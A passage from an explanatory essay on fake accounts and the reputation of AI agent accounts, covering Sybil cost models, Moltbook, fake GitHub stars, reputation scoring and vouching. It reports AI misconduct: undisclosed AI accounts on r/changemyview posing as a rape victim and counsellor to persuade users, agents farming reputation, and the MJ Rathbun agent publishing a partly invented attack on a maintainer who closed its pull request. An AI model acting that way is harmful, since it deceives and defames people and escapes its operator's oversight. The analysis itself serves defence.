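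The trusted authority can also be whoever hands out internet addresses. Douceur points out that some networks tell machines apart by these addresses and so depend on whoever issues them, often without the networks' designers realising it. A site that asks for a phone number depends on phone companies in the same way. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that Douceur doesn't explain how an authority would make sure each party gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive, and the authority also has to catch lost and stolen identities.

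Most platforms don't pay for that. They settle for making extra accounts cost something, so what matters is whether the cost is high enough.

### When an attack pays

Let *g* be what an attacker gains from one account over its life, *c* the cost of creating it, *u* the monthly cost of keeping it and *t* the number of months it lasts. The attack pays when

*g* > *c* + *ut*

Now suppose the platform allows *k* agent accounts per verified person, and that an attacker can rent a verified person's identity for *r* dollars. Each account then costs an extra *r*/*k*, so the attack pays when

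*g* > *c* + *ut* + *r*/*k*

The table applies this to 1,000 accounts. All the inputs are illustrative: each account earns the attacker 40 cents, upkeep is negligible and renting an identity costs $20.

| Cost per account | Cap per verified person | Identities to rent | Total cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | None | 0 | $100 | $300 profit |
| $5.00 | None | 0 | $5,000 | $4,600 loss |
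| $0.10 | 100 | 10 | $300 | $100 profit |
| $0.10 | 10 | 100 | $2,100 | $1,700 loss |
| $0.10 | 1 | 1,000 | $20,100 | $19,700 loss |

With these numbers, any cap of 66 accounts or fewer makes the attack unprofitable. A platform could therefore set a fairly generous cap to accommodate legitimate users with several accounts and still deter this attacker. It would also have to count accounts that aren't labeled as agents, or the attacker could evade the cap by leaving off the label.

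Many sites text a code to a new user's phone, but vendors sell access to numbers that can receive one. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of these prices covering more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a verification cost an average of $0.10 for X or Instagram and $1.02 for WhatsApp in the year to July 2025. The average price across platforms was $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules.

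The list price of a verification understates its real cost if buyers also pay for failed attempts. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large provider's service worked 21% of the time and another's worked over 90% of the time. If buyers pay for failures, a ten-cent verification costs about 48 cents per working account with the first provider and about 11 cents with the second. A cost of 48 cents would wipe out the profit in the example, without the platform charging honest users anything.

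The model is least reliable when gains are uneven. A company might need only forty votes to get an advertisement to the top of a forum. Forty accounts would cost $4 at the low price and $200 at the high one, and the advertisement could be worth more than either. A cap of three accounts per person would be a stronger deterrent, because the operator would need 13 other people to lend their identities, and any of them could report the operator.

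Price also does little to stop an attacker with a political goal and a large budget. The Cambridge team found that verification prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections, probably because of higher demand. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily address voters in another.

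### Undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview

The University of Zurich experiment mentioned earlier shows what a small team can do with a few dozen accounts. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind.

The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how its accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply, and one of them reviewed every comment for harmful content before it went up. After dropping deleted posts, they had 478 results:

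| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI that also had the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The comparison between the AI and human comments is weaker than it looks because the team randomised the kind of AI reply but not whether a person or an AI replied. The team also left out posts that needed recent knowledge to answer, and more than half the posts dropped out of the analysis. Still, these weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Personal details about the poster made almost no difference.

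The team tried to start 34 accounts. Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them within two weeks, according to Ho (2025) in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The draft says that none of the forum's users ever raised the possibility that the comments were AI-generated. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* describes the survival of the other 13 accounts as an unanswered question. At that survival rate, an attacker has to open about 2.6 accounts for each one that lasts. This would raise the price of a surviving account from 10 cents to 26 cents, still less than the 40 cents each account earns in the example.

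A strict cap wouldn't have reduced the number of comments much, because the 13 accounts posted only 10 to 15 a day in total, which one account could manage. Having more accounts let the team present more life stories. According to the moderators' statement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A single account that claimed to be all of these would soon have looked odd to anyone who read its history.

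The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 of the comments. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators say they would have refused permission. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Reddit suspended the accounts and that the university formally warned the lead researcher. The team decided not to publish. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots on the forum. Any loss of trust would harm the forum's users, but the attacker's calculation doesn't include that harm.

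### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and soon reported 1.5 million members. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports that it found the site's database exposed and counted about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Moltbook had no limit on how fast someone could register agents and no way of checking that an agent was an AI rather than a person with a script.

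The Daily Wire's *Did AI Social Network Moltbook Need Humans After All* reports that Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, registered about 500,000 of the agents himself. Without those, the average falls to about 59 agents per owner. The average also doesn't show whether most owners had dozens of agents or a few owners had nearly all of them. And the database listed owners by email address and X handle, which are easy to get, so fewer than 17,000 people may have owned the agents. If the owners were all real and distinct, a cap of five agents each would have limited the site to 85,000 agents.

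Nobody knows exactly how much of the activity on Moltbook came from people. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure this from the timing of posts. OpenClaw's heartbeat had agents check the site at regular intervals, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore calculated each agent's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours would have a coefficient of 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours have the same average but a coefficient of 1.16.

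Li had data on 55,932 agents over 14 days, and 9,838 of them had posted at least five times. Of these, Li classifies the 15.3% with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a coefficient above 1 as human-influenced. The other 29.9% fell in between. None of the six themes that made Moltbook famous, such as a crab-based religion, started with an agent in the autonomous group.

The timing data are sound, but it is doubtful that they separate autonomous agents from human-influenced ones. An autonomous agent will also post irregularly if it finds nothing worth posting on some of its visits, and a person's script can post at regular intervals. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which operators had to reconnect their agents. Li reports in one part of the paper that human-influenced agents came back first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, but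 in another part that autonomous agents came back first because they didn't need reconnecting. These findings contradict each other, so the 54.8% is best read as the share of agents that posted irregularly.

The distinction between autonomous and human-directed activity may also matter less than it seems. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write agents' persona files and other instructions, so an agent that runs untouched for weeks may still be spreading its operator's spam. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that changes to agents' instructions could alter posting and voting rates overnight, and that votes on the site carried little information. To protect a vote, a platform needs to know which accounts share an operator, and whether that operator was directing them at the time matters much less.

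Li's strongest evidence is about coordination. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of the total in that part of the data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Their share of comments later fell to 0.5%. Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

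### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub stars are tempting to fake because developers use them to choose software and investors use them to judge start-ups. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. The first was an account that starred one project and did almost nothing else. The second was "lockstep", in which a group of at least 50 accounts starred the same 10 or more projects within short periods.

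Researchers found about 6 million suspected fake stars on GitHub. They kept only projects with a sudden spike of such stars, because fake accounts also star popular projects that never paid for stars. That left 18,617 projects and 301,000 accounts. At the peak in July 2024, 16.66% of the projects that gained 50 or more stars that month had a fake star campaign.

The tool can't prove that any particular star is fake, so the researchers tested it indirectly. It found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that others had already documented. By January 2025, 90% of the suspected projects and 57% of the suspected accounts had disappeared from GitHub, compared with about 5% of projects and 4% of accounts in random samples. This is good evidence that the tool detects abuse, though the evidence is weaker for accounts than for projects.

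Buying stars didn't work very well for projects that stayed online. A 1% increase in fake stars went with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, followed by a small decline. By comparison, a 1% increase in real stars went with 0.36% more real stars the next month. Poorly run projects may be more likely to buy stars, so the purchase may not have caused the decline. Most campaigns, however, promoted projects that were active for less than ten days, many of them probably malware posing as pirated software or game cheats.

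The data end almost a year before OpenClaw's release, so they provide little evidence about agents. About 78% of the accounts did almost nothing but star projects. An agent could give each account a more believable history, and the researchers already couldn't classify some accounts from their profiles.

### Coordinated AI personas

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns about swarms, which it defines as sets of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to people's responses and need little human oversight. Detectors generally look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, so a swarm with distinct personas would be harder to find.

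*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which is about Africa, adds a four-level scale for distinguishing swarms from simpler operations. The second level covers accounts with different personas that people still largely direct, so someone who uses AI to manage several accounts isn't necessarily running a swarm. The Zurich accounts weren't a swarm, because a researcher reviewed every comment. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. This shows that large groups of AI accounts exist, but not how independently they operate.

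Evidence from Moltbook is somewhat reassuring about detection. The four busiest accounts posted more varied comments than ordinary users did, so a search for repeated text would probably have missed them, but they could still be detected by the timing of their comments. The variety also makes it unclear whether one operator or several ran the accounts. A platform has a better chance of finding out than outside researchers do, because it can see additional data such as network addresses and sign-up details.

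### Choosing a defence, and whom it will hurt

**Raising the cost** of an account works against attackers who want a small profit from each one. Governments can help by outlawing SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards behind many fake accounts. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to do so. But a flat fee of five dollars wouldn't deter a propaganda agency, and it may keep out a teenager or someone in a poor country.

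A refundable deposit is fairer. Suppose a platform holds $5 for a year and keeps the money if it bans the account. If it catches 60% of fake accounts and wrongly bans 1% of honest ones, the deposit costs an attacker $3 per account on average and an honest user five cents. Some people still can't spare $5 for a year.

To enforce a cap per person, a platform needs some way to recognise when the same person signs up again, such as a personhood credential. Without one, GitHub can't easily enforce its limit on free accounts. Better checks don't fully solve the problem. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop advertising TikTok accounts that had apparently passed China's national ID check.

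Caps also hurt people with good reasons for a second account. A nurse may post under his own name and ask about his depression under another. Someone hiding from a violent former partner may need an account that nobody can connect to the old one. Even a generous cap can harm them if the platform keeps a record linking the accounts, since a leak would expose them. Strict phone checks can also hurt people with good reasons to avoid them. Malaysiakini (2025) notes that some people buy verifications for legitimate purposes, such as getting around censorship.

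A platform can avoid much of this harm by limiting votes instead of accounts. Marta could have as many honestly labelled agents as she can supervise, but they would share one vote on each post. That would protect the ranking, though it wouldn't have stopped the Zurich team from arguing under 13 names.

**A trust graph** is a map of which accounts vouch for which others. Suppose a forum admits anyone two members vouch for. Marta and her brother could then admit all forty Pips, as Douceur's third step predicts. Limiting each member to three vouches would only slow them down. They could admit three Pips, which would have nine vouches between them, enough to admit four more, and so on.

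The forum can do better by looking at how the accounts on the map connect. The Pips all vouch for each other, but only Marta and her brother connect them to everyone else, so the forum could give the whole cluster little more weight than those two people. However, this method wrongly treats any close-knit group the same way. Twenty Portuguese translators who joined together and know nobody else on the forum would look much like twenty Pips. Newcomers without friends there may not get in at all.

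**Detecting coordinated behaviour** requires no effort from honest users, but it can wrongly flag them. If a teacher asks 60 students to star the same ten tutorials in a month, the students' accounts could match the lockstep pattern. Family members on one internet connection can also look like one operator. The tool built by He and colleagues would, by their calculation, wrongly accuse about 180 projects of buying stars even if it were 99% precise. They therefore named only obviously malicious projects and warn that the tool's findings aren't enough to justify punishment.

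They suggest that GitHub could instead ignore stars from suspicious accounts or give them less weight. This is much better than a ban for a student who has done nothing wrong, but people can't appeal if they don't know their votes have stopped counting. A platform could discount the votes immediately, while it investigates, and tell the account's owner within a few weeks. A real attacker would also learn that the platform had noticed, but the vote would usually be over by then.

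## Judging the reputation of an agent account

A cap on accounts gives Ines some protection against forty Pips, but it doesn't help her decide how far to trust the one Pip that has been correcting her documentation for three months. She can judge that from its record, which shows the changes that maintainers accepted, the ones they rejected, and any complaints.

In *Reputation Systems* (2000), an article about sites such as eBay, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues write that a reputation helps people predict how someone will behave and gives that person something to lose by behaving badly. For this to work, the holder has to last long enough to expect future dealings, people have to share what happened in past ones, and others have to use that information when deciding whom to trust. GitHub is good for sharing this information, since anyone can read an account's old pull requests, but it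 is hard to know which parts of an agent have stayed the same since then.

### Prediction and deterrence when the agent can change

A person's record helps predict their conduct because the same person will be acting next time. If Marta has switched Pip to another model, three months of accurate corrections are little evidence that the new model is accurate. They are still some evidence of Marta's judgment, since she chose a model that worked and presumably noticed when it didn't. If she sells the account, her judgment no longer helps predict how it will behave.

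A stranger who copied Pip's workspace and used the same model could run an agent that corrects spelling as well as Pip does. But Ines wouldn't know who runs the copy or what they have changed, so she shouldn't credit it with Pip's history.

Deterrence has to work on whoever can change the agent's behaviour, mainly Marta. An instruction in the persona file to protect Pip's good name might help, but she can delete it. How much she stands to lose depends on whether people connect Pip with her. *How online misinformation works* (2025) points out that people who keep a pseudonym on a platform have a reason to protect its standing there, but that lies told under it needn't damage their real-life reputation. Marta can lose only the account if Pip's profile is blank, but if it names her, her translation clients may hear about Pip's misconduct.

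### Why free names make newcomers suspect

An operator can also escape a bad record by dropping the account and starting again under a new name, which is called whitewashing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this harms everyone else.

In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see the history of each name. After each round, a fraction *α* of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

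If players can't change names, they can all cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. This arrangement fails if players can change names freely, because a cheater can take a new name and be treated like any newcomer. The players could instead agree to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake or troublemaker would end cooperation for everyone.

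An arrangement that survives is "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them. In a large population where mistakes are rare, established players have to do this with probability

*q* = 1 / ((1 − *α*)(2 − *α*))

If a tenth of the players leave each round, *q* is about 0.58. A player who cheats gains 1 point now and has a 90% chance of playing the next round. A cheater who returns as a newcomer then loses 1.9*q* points on average. The expected loss is therefore 0.9 × 1.9 × 0.58, or about 1 point, which cancels the gain.

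The average payoff falls from 1 point per round to 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), or about 0.95. The loss grows with turnover, reaching 14% if a quarter of the players leave each round. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does substantially better, so some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when names are free, even though most newcomers have done nothing wrong.

Open-source projects already impose a kind of dues when they review a newcomer's first changes more strictly. But dues only deter operators from replacing an account that has a bad reputation with a new one (whitewashing) if they burden the operator. A human newcomer spends evenings on those first changes, while an agent can fix a hundred typos overnight. Requiring two hundred would mostly deter humans. Projects would do better to ask for something that takes the operator's own time, such as explaining a change.

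Friedman and Resnick considered charging an entry fee for each name, but the fee could shut out poorer players. They preferred "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, an early form of the personhood credential that gives each person one pseudonym per site. People could still join without such an identifier, but others would have good reason to be wary of them.

### When whitewashing pays

Suppose an agent does paid work and its clients pay in advance. Let *b* be the money its operator could take without doing the work, *s* the cost of setting up a new account, *l* the monthly income lost while clients trust the new account less, and *m* the number of months until it catches up. Leaving aside the risk of legal action, taking the money and starting again pays when

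*b* > *s* + *lm*

In these invented cases, *s* is $10 and *l* is $150:

| Money the operator could take | Time to rebuild the record | Cost of starting again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 6 months | $910 | $410 loss |
| $500 | Half a month | $85 | $415 gain |
| $2,000 | 6 months | $910 | $1,090 gain |
| $2,000, with a $1,500 deposit at stake | 6 months | $2,410 | $410 loss |

The second row describes the main worry about agents, because anything that makes a record faster to build also reduces the loss from abandoning it.

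*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses the problem in the third row in more detail. A better reputation brings in more business, so the operator has more to lose but also more to steal. A long, clean record therefore doesn't make an account steadily safer to trust with money. The paper studies a deposit that grows with the amount of business and that the operator loses after misconduct, but this deposit also makes honest work more expensive.

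In the model, a cheat can also keep the old name. A long record with one terrible entry may still attract more work than an empty one, particularly if clients look only at the average.

### Truth Terminal: followers and money

Truth Terminal, an AI persona on X, has drawn far more attention than most agents. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, built it by further training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations with a version of Claude, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. It first posted in June 2024. Helm's *It's AI! It's Crypto—It's Crypto Meets AI!* reports that it had only a few dozen followers until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed it that summer. In July, Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, according to Arkham (2024), a cryptocurrency data company.

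In October 2024 an anonymous account responded to one of Truth Terminal's posts about "Goatse", an old internet joke, and a joke cryptocurrency followed. Ayrey says neither he nor the bot created it. *An AI became a crypto millionaire. Now it's fighting to become a person* (2025) reports that one of the coins based on the bot's posts was briefly worth more than $1 billion before settling at around $80 million. By October 2025 Truth Terminal had nearly 250,000 followers.

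Accounts conflict on how much Ayrey steered the bot. Arkham describes it as posting freely, but *Goatseus Maximus*, an article about the coin, reports that Ayrey approved its posts before they went live. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* adds that he controlled its wallet and that the bot could only produce text and memes. The model evidently wrote the jokes, but Ayrey may have chosen which ones the public saw.

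Truth Terminal's followers are good evidence that it is entertaining, but not that people should rely on its posts, especially since people who held the coins had a financial reason to promote it.

### AI Village: websites, emails and a fundraiser

AI Village is a long-running public experiment by AI Digest, which gives agents from several companies goals to pursue together. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google workspace, according to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

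In October 2025 the agents spent a week building personal websites, and five published theirs. They then tried to reduce global poverty. They emailed more than 50 non-profits and got no replies, and a planned Reddit campaign also failed. These details come from AI Digest's timeline summaries, which were written by a Claude model and carry a warning that they may contain mistakes.

Some of the agents' public record makes sense only to someone who knows what happened behind it. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro published a plea for help as a "trapped AI" after believing for two weeks that it was stuck, when it had actually been clicking in the wrong places.

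AI Digest chooses the agents' goals and runs their software, and in 2025 human visitors could also advise the agents in the group chat. By the 2026 fundraiser, only agents could use the chat. They raised less money than the year before, although AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* judges their work more impressive. It attributes the drop partly to the loss of human help and partly to the fading novelty of a fundraiser run by AI. Anyone who had used the 2025 total to predict the 2026 total would have guessed too high, because visitors had helped the agents in 2025.

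The agents are at least open about who runs them. One posted about the fundraiser as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an Effective Altruism Forum site for bots, where it introduced itself as an AI and linked to AI Digest. The village also names agents after their models, so a new model becomes a new agent and doesn't inherit another's record. When Marta changes Pip's model, readers don't see a new name that would alert them to the change.

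### Accepted work on GitHub, and the xz backdoor

The GitHub profile of an agent that called itself Kai Gritun dates from 1 February 2026. Within days the agent had opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories, and 22 projects had accepted its work, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). It then emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB, citing its accepted work on OpenClaw and offering to help. It described itself in the email as an autonomous agent, but its profile didn't disclose that it was an AI.

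Kai Gritun also advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw, so somebody probably stood to gain from its reputation. It is unclear how much that person steered the agent, since "autonomous" was its own description. Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, called the agent's activity "reputation farming" but found nothing malicious in the work, which had passed human review.

The human precedent is the backdoor in xz, a widely used set of compression tools. A contributor known as Jia Tan began sending useful changes in 2021. Other accounts, which many people now suspect belonged to the same operation, pressed the project's overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 added hidden code that could have given an attacker access to many servers. A developer found it by accident that March while investigating slow logins.

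Socket, which sells protection against such attacks, fears that agents could build the same kind of trust much faster. Kai Gritun's record doesn't establish that, because the 22 projects accepted mostly unremarkable fixes, which takes far less trust than handing over control of a project. The more convincing worry is that one operator could have agents do two years of helpful work on fifty projects at once, when doing it on one project took a great deal of somebody's time.

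### How a reviewer can weigh a record

Suppose Marta asks Ines to let Pip merge its own documentation fixes without a review. Ines could go through the record like this:

1. She decides what the trust is for. A good record on spelling is relevant to documentation and almost irrelevant to the code that reads dates.
2. She finds out who answers for Pip. The profile should link to Marta, and Marta should reply from her own account.
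3. She counts work that somebody else had to accept, such as merged changes in projects with active reviewers. She ignores stars and followers, which are easy to buy. She also ignores comments on finished work. Pursell (2024), in *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs*, passed on maintainers' reports of accounts that commented on or approved issues and pull requests that were already closed.
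4. She reads the failures. Rejected changes, later reversals and complaints often reveal more than the successes, as does the way Marta handled them. A lack of complaints is weak evidence, because people often avoid leaving negative feedback for fear of retaliation, as Resnick and colleagues found on eBay.
5. She gives recent work more weight and asks Marta whether the model, the persona file or the operator has changed.
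6. She grants the smallest permission that would help and keeps checking a random sample.

Cairn, a system in which agents rate the tools, websites and other agents they use, has an explicit formula for the fifth step. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe how each rating loses half its weight every three days. If *n* is the remaining weight of all the ratings and *g* the weight of the good ones, then

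score = *n*/(*n* + 3) × (1 + *g*)/(2 + *n*) + 3/(*n* + 3) × ½

An agent with no ratings scores 0.5. Ten fresh, perfect ratings raise the score to 0.82, but without new ones it falls to 0.72 after three days and is back to almost exactly 0.5 after a month. Cairn also reports how much evidence is behind each score, so that an unrated agent doesn't look like a mediocre one. A half-life of three days may suit web tools that can break at any moment, but several months makes more sense for Pip.

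In Chard and colleagues' simulations, the formula identified 95% of the agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad. But it relied on new ratings, which stopped coming in when agents avoided every peer with a low score. In that case, the system failed to identify most of the persistent liars.

Ines would have a similar problem if she stopped reading Pip's changes. If she checks one in five at random and Pip starts making bad ones, she has only an 11% chance of missing ten in a row. But she has an 80% chance of missing any single bad change, so sampling suits only work that she can easily undo.

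Some events should reduce or cancel the trust that an account has earned:

| Event | How Ines might notice | What to do with the record |
|---|---|---|
| A new operator | The profile links to someone else | Start from zero |
| A stolen login | Sudden changes in tone, working hours or targets | Suspend permissions until Marta confirms from her own account |
| A new model | Marta says so, or the mistakes look different | Keep the evidence about Marta, but review the next 20 changes in full |
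| An edited persona file | Pip becomes ruder, or takes on other tasks | The same |
| A new kind of work | Pip sends code instead of corrections | Treat Pip as a newcomer for that work |
| Months of inactivity | A gap in the history | Review the next few changes in full |
| Deliberate deception | A hidden change, or a false statement about testing | Start from zero, however good the average, and review Marta's other agents |

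### How vouching works

Vouching lets a newcomer rely on an existing member's reputation. In a simple scheme, a project maintainer, Ines, keeps a list of people who may open pull requests, and anyone on the list can add a newcomer by vouching for them. If the newcomer causes trouble, Ines removes the newcomer and may stop the person who vouched from vouching again.

Counting vouches isn't enough to judge an agent account, because forty fake accounts could all vouch for each other. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof that no scoring rule can resist fake accounts if it treats all accounts symmetrically. Some rules that start from particular trusted accounts can resist them.

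For example, Ines could give herself 100 points and have every member pass on half of their points, divided equally among the people they vouch for. If she vouches for five people, including Marta, each gets 10 points. Marta can then pass on 5 points, which would all go to a single Pip or be split among forty Pips at an eighth of a point each. If the Pips vouched only for each other, they could raise their combined total to at most 10 points.

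The weak spot is a member who vouches carelessly. An attacker can gain Ines's trust by fooling somebody she trusts, or somebody that person trusts. Penalties make members more careful, but if the penalties are too harsh, nobody will vouch for a stranger.

A vouch for an agent should name the agent's operator and the work the vouch covers, such as "Pip, run by Marta, for documentation", and should lapse if either changes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly proposes building an agent's reputation from signed statements about particular kinds of work instead of a single score.

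### Should the agent or the operator get the credit?

The case for letting agents earn their own reputations is that they differ in quality, even when one person runs them. Marta's spelling agent may be excellent and her coding agent terrible, and a single reputation for Marta would hide this. *AgentReputation* (2026) argues for separate reputations by type of work for a similar reason, though it leaves open how a newcomer should get started. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes starting agents under strict limits and compulsory oversight, then giving them more freedom as their record improves. This also gives an operator who wants to stay anonymous a way to earn trust and a reason to keep the account.

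The case for crediting only the operator is that the operator decides what the agent becomes. Aisle, a security company, used its agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). If the agent started sending false reports, Aisle could lose customers, and it could fix the agent or switch it off.

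Separate reputations also let an operator keep the lucky agents and drop the rest. Suppose an operator runs ten careless agents, each with a 30% chance of getting through its first month without a complaint. There is a 97% chance that at least one will have a clean record, and the operator can present that one to Ines. If she could see all ten under one operator, she would also see that about seven had complaints.

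Crediting only the operator also has drawbacks. It requires a reliable link between the agent and a person, which many honest operators can't or won't provide. It could also make Ines too trusting of a careful operator's new, untested agent.

The choice should depend on what the trusted party will be allowed to do. It is reasonable to use an agent's own record to decide whether to review its work less closely when that work is easy to check and undo, like Pip's documentation fixes. Control over releases, or the power to admit other contributors, should go to a person whose identity the project has checked, and misconduct by an agent should count against that person as well. A long record of good work and a human-sounding name were enough for Jia Tan to get control of xz, which is a reason to insist on the check.

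## Tracing the operator when an agent account does harm

Damage to an agent's reputation does little harm to its operator if nobody can connect the two. The operator of crabby-rathbun, the account that attacked matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh in February 2026, eventually came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published most of the evidence he gathered, so the case shows how far an investigation can get without a court.

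### The attack on Shambaugh

The agent called itself MJ Rathbun. Its website's *About MJ Rathbun* page listed programming languages and an interest in earning cryptocurrency, but did not name an operator. Its pull request replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three places. The agent's log of the incident, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), reports a 36% reduction in time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

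In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four blog posts about the case, Shambaugh describes closing the request as routine. Matplotlib required a human to show that they understood any new code, and the agent, according to its website, ran on OpenClaw. The maintainers had also reserved the task for beginners. Shambaugh explains in his second post that he spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to do it, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone.

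The agent used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's past contributions, then published a post of about 1,100 words on its website. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, pointing out that the project had accepted his own 25% speed-up, and speculated that he was afraid of AI replacing him. It invented some of the details. The agent then linked to the post in a comment on the closed pull request. The link had the wrong format, so the agent deleted the comment and posted another.

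Within three days the agent had apologised on GitHub and in a new blog post. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept sending changes to other projects.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The count was informal, but it suggests the attack persuaded some readers. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations Shambaugh had never written or said. It admitted that AI had fabricated them and withdrew the article.

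### The operator's statement and the persona file

About six days after the attack, a statement from the operator appeared on the agent's blog. Most of what anyone knows about how the agent ran comes from this statement, which nobody has independently verified.

The operator called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several companies and told the agent to schedule its own work, find bugs and blog about what it did. When the agent told the operator about a comment on GitHub, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

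The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted, and said their only response to the bad feedback was to tell the agent "you should act more professional". The statement, as reproduced in Shambaugh's fourth post, includes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

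The operator also published the agent's persona file. It was based on OpenClaw's template, but described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The rule "Don't be an asshole" and a ban on leaking private information appeared near the end.

Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. People often need elaborate prompts to trick a model into misbehaving, and this file had none. The file also permitted the agent to edit it, and the operator claimed not to know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. The agent had spent time on Moltbook and may have picked up ideas there.

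A separate post by the agent contained almost the same persona file, but without the last few lines. This is weak corroboration because the operator could publish on the site where both copies appeared.

### Did the operator direct the attack?

Shambaugh asked readers for help analysing the account's activity, and Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract it from GitHub. Shambaugh reported in his third post that the account had a continuous 59-hour session, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the attack 8 hours into it. A person would have had to sleep, so the session's length is good evidence that software was producing the activity.

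It is much weaker evidence that the operator hadn't asked for the attack, since sending a one-line instruction takes only a few seconds and leaves no trace on GitHub. Willison raised the same doubt at the time. Shambaugh weighed three explanations:

| Explanation | His odds | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attacked without being told to | 75% | The 59-hour session, long posts produced faster than a person could write them, the apology, and the operator's denial | Nobody can check the denial or see the operator's messages |
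| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could send messages throughout, stayed anonymous and waited six days to come forward | A careless or frightened operator might have done the same |
| A person wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and people may have written many of the posts on Moltbook | The activity and the writing style both point to software |

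The odds are Shambaugh's judgement, not a calculation. The operator's denial shouldn't change them much. Suppose the evidence on GitHub made an unprompted attack three times as likely as an ordered one. If 95% of operators who hadn't ordered the attack would deny ordering it, and 80% of those who had would also deny it, the denial would raise the odds that the attack was unprompted only from 3:1 to about 3.6:1.

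The Moltbook evidence for the third explanation is also weak, because it comes from the study that mainly measured how irregularly agents posted. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News. That could have given the operator a financial motive, although Shambaugh thinks strangers were probably trying to profit from the attention.

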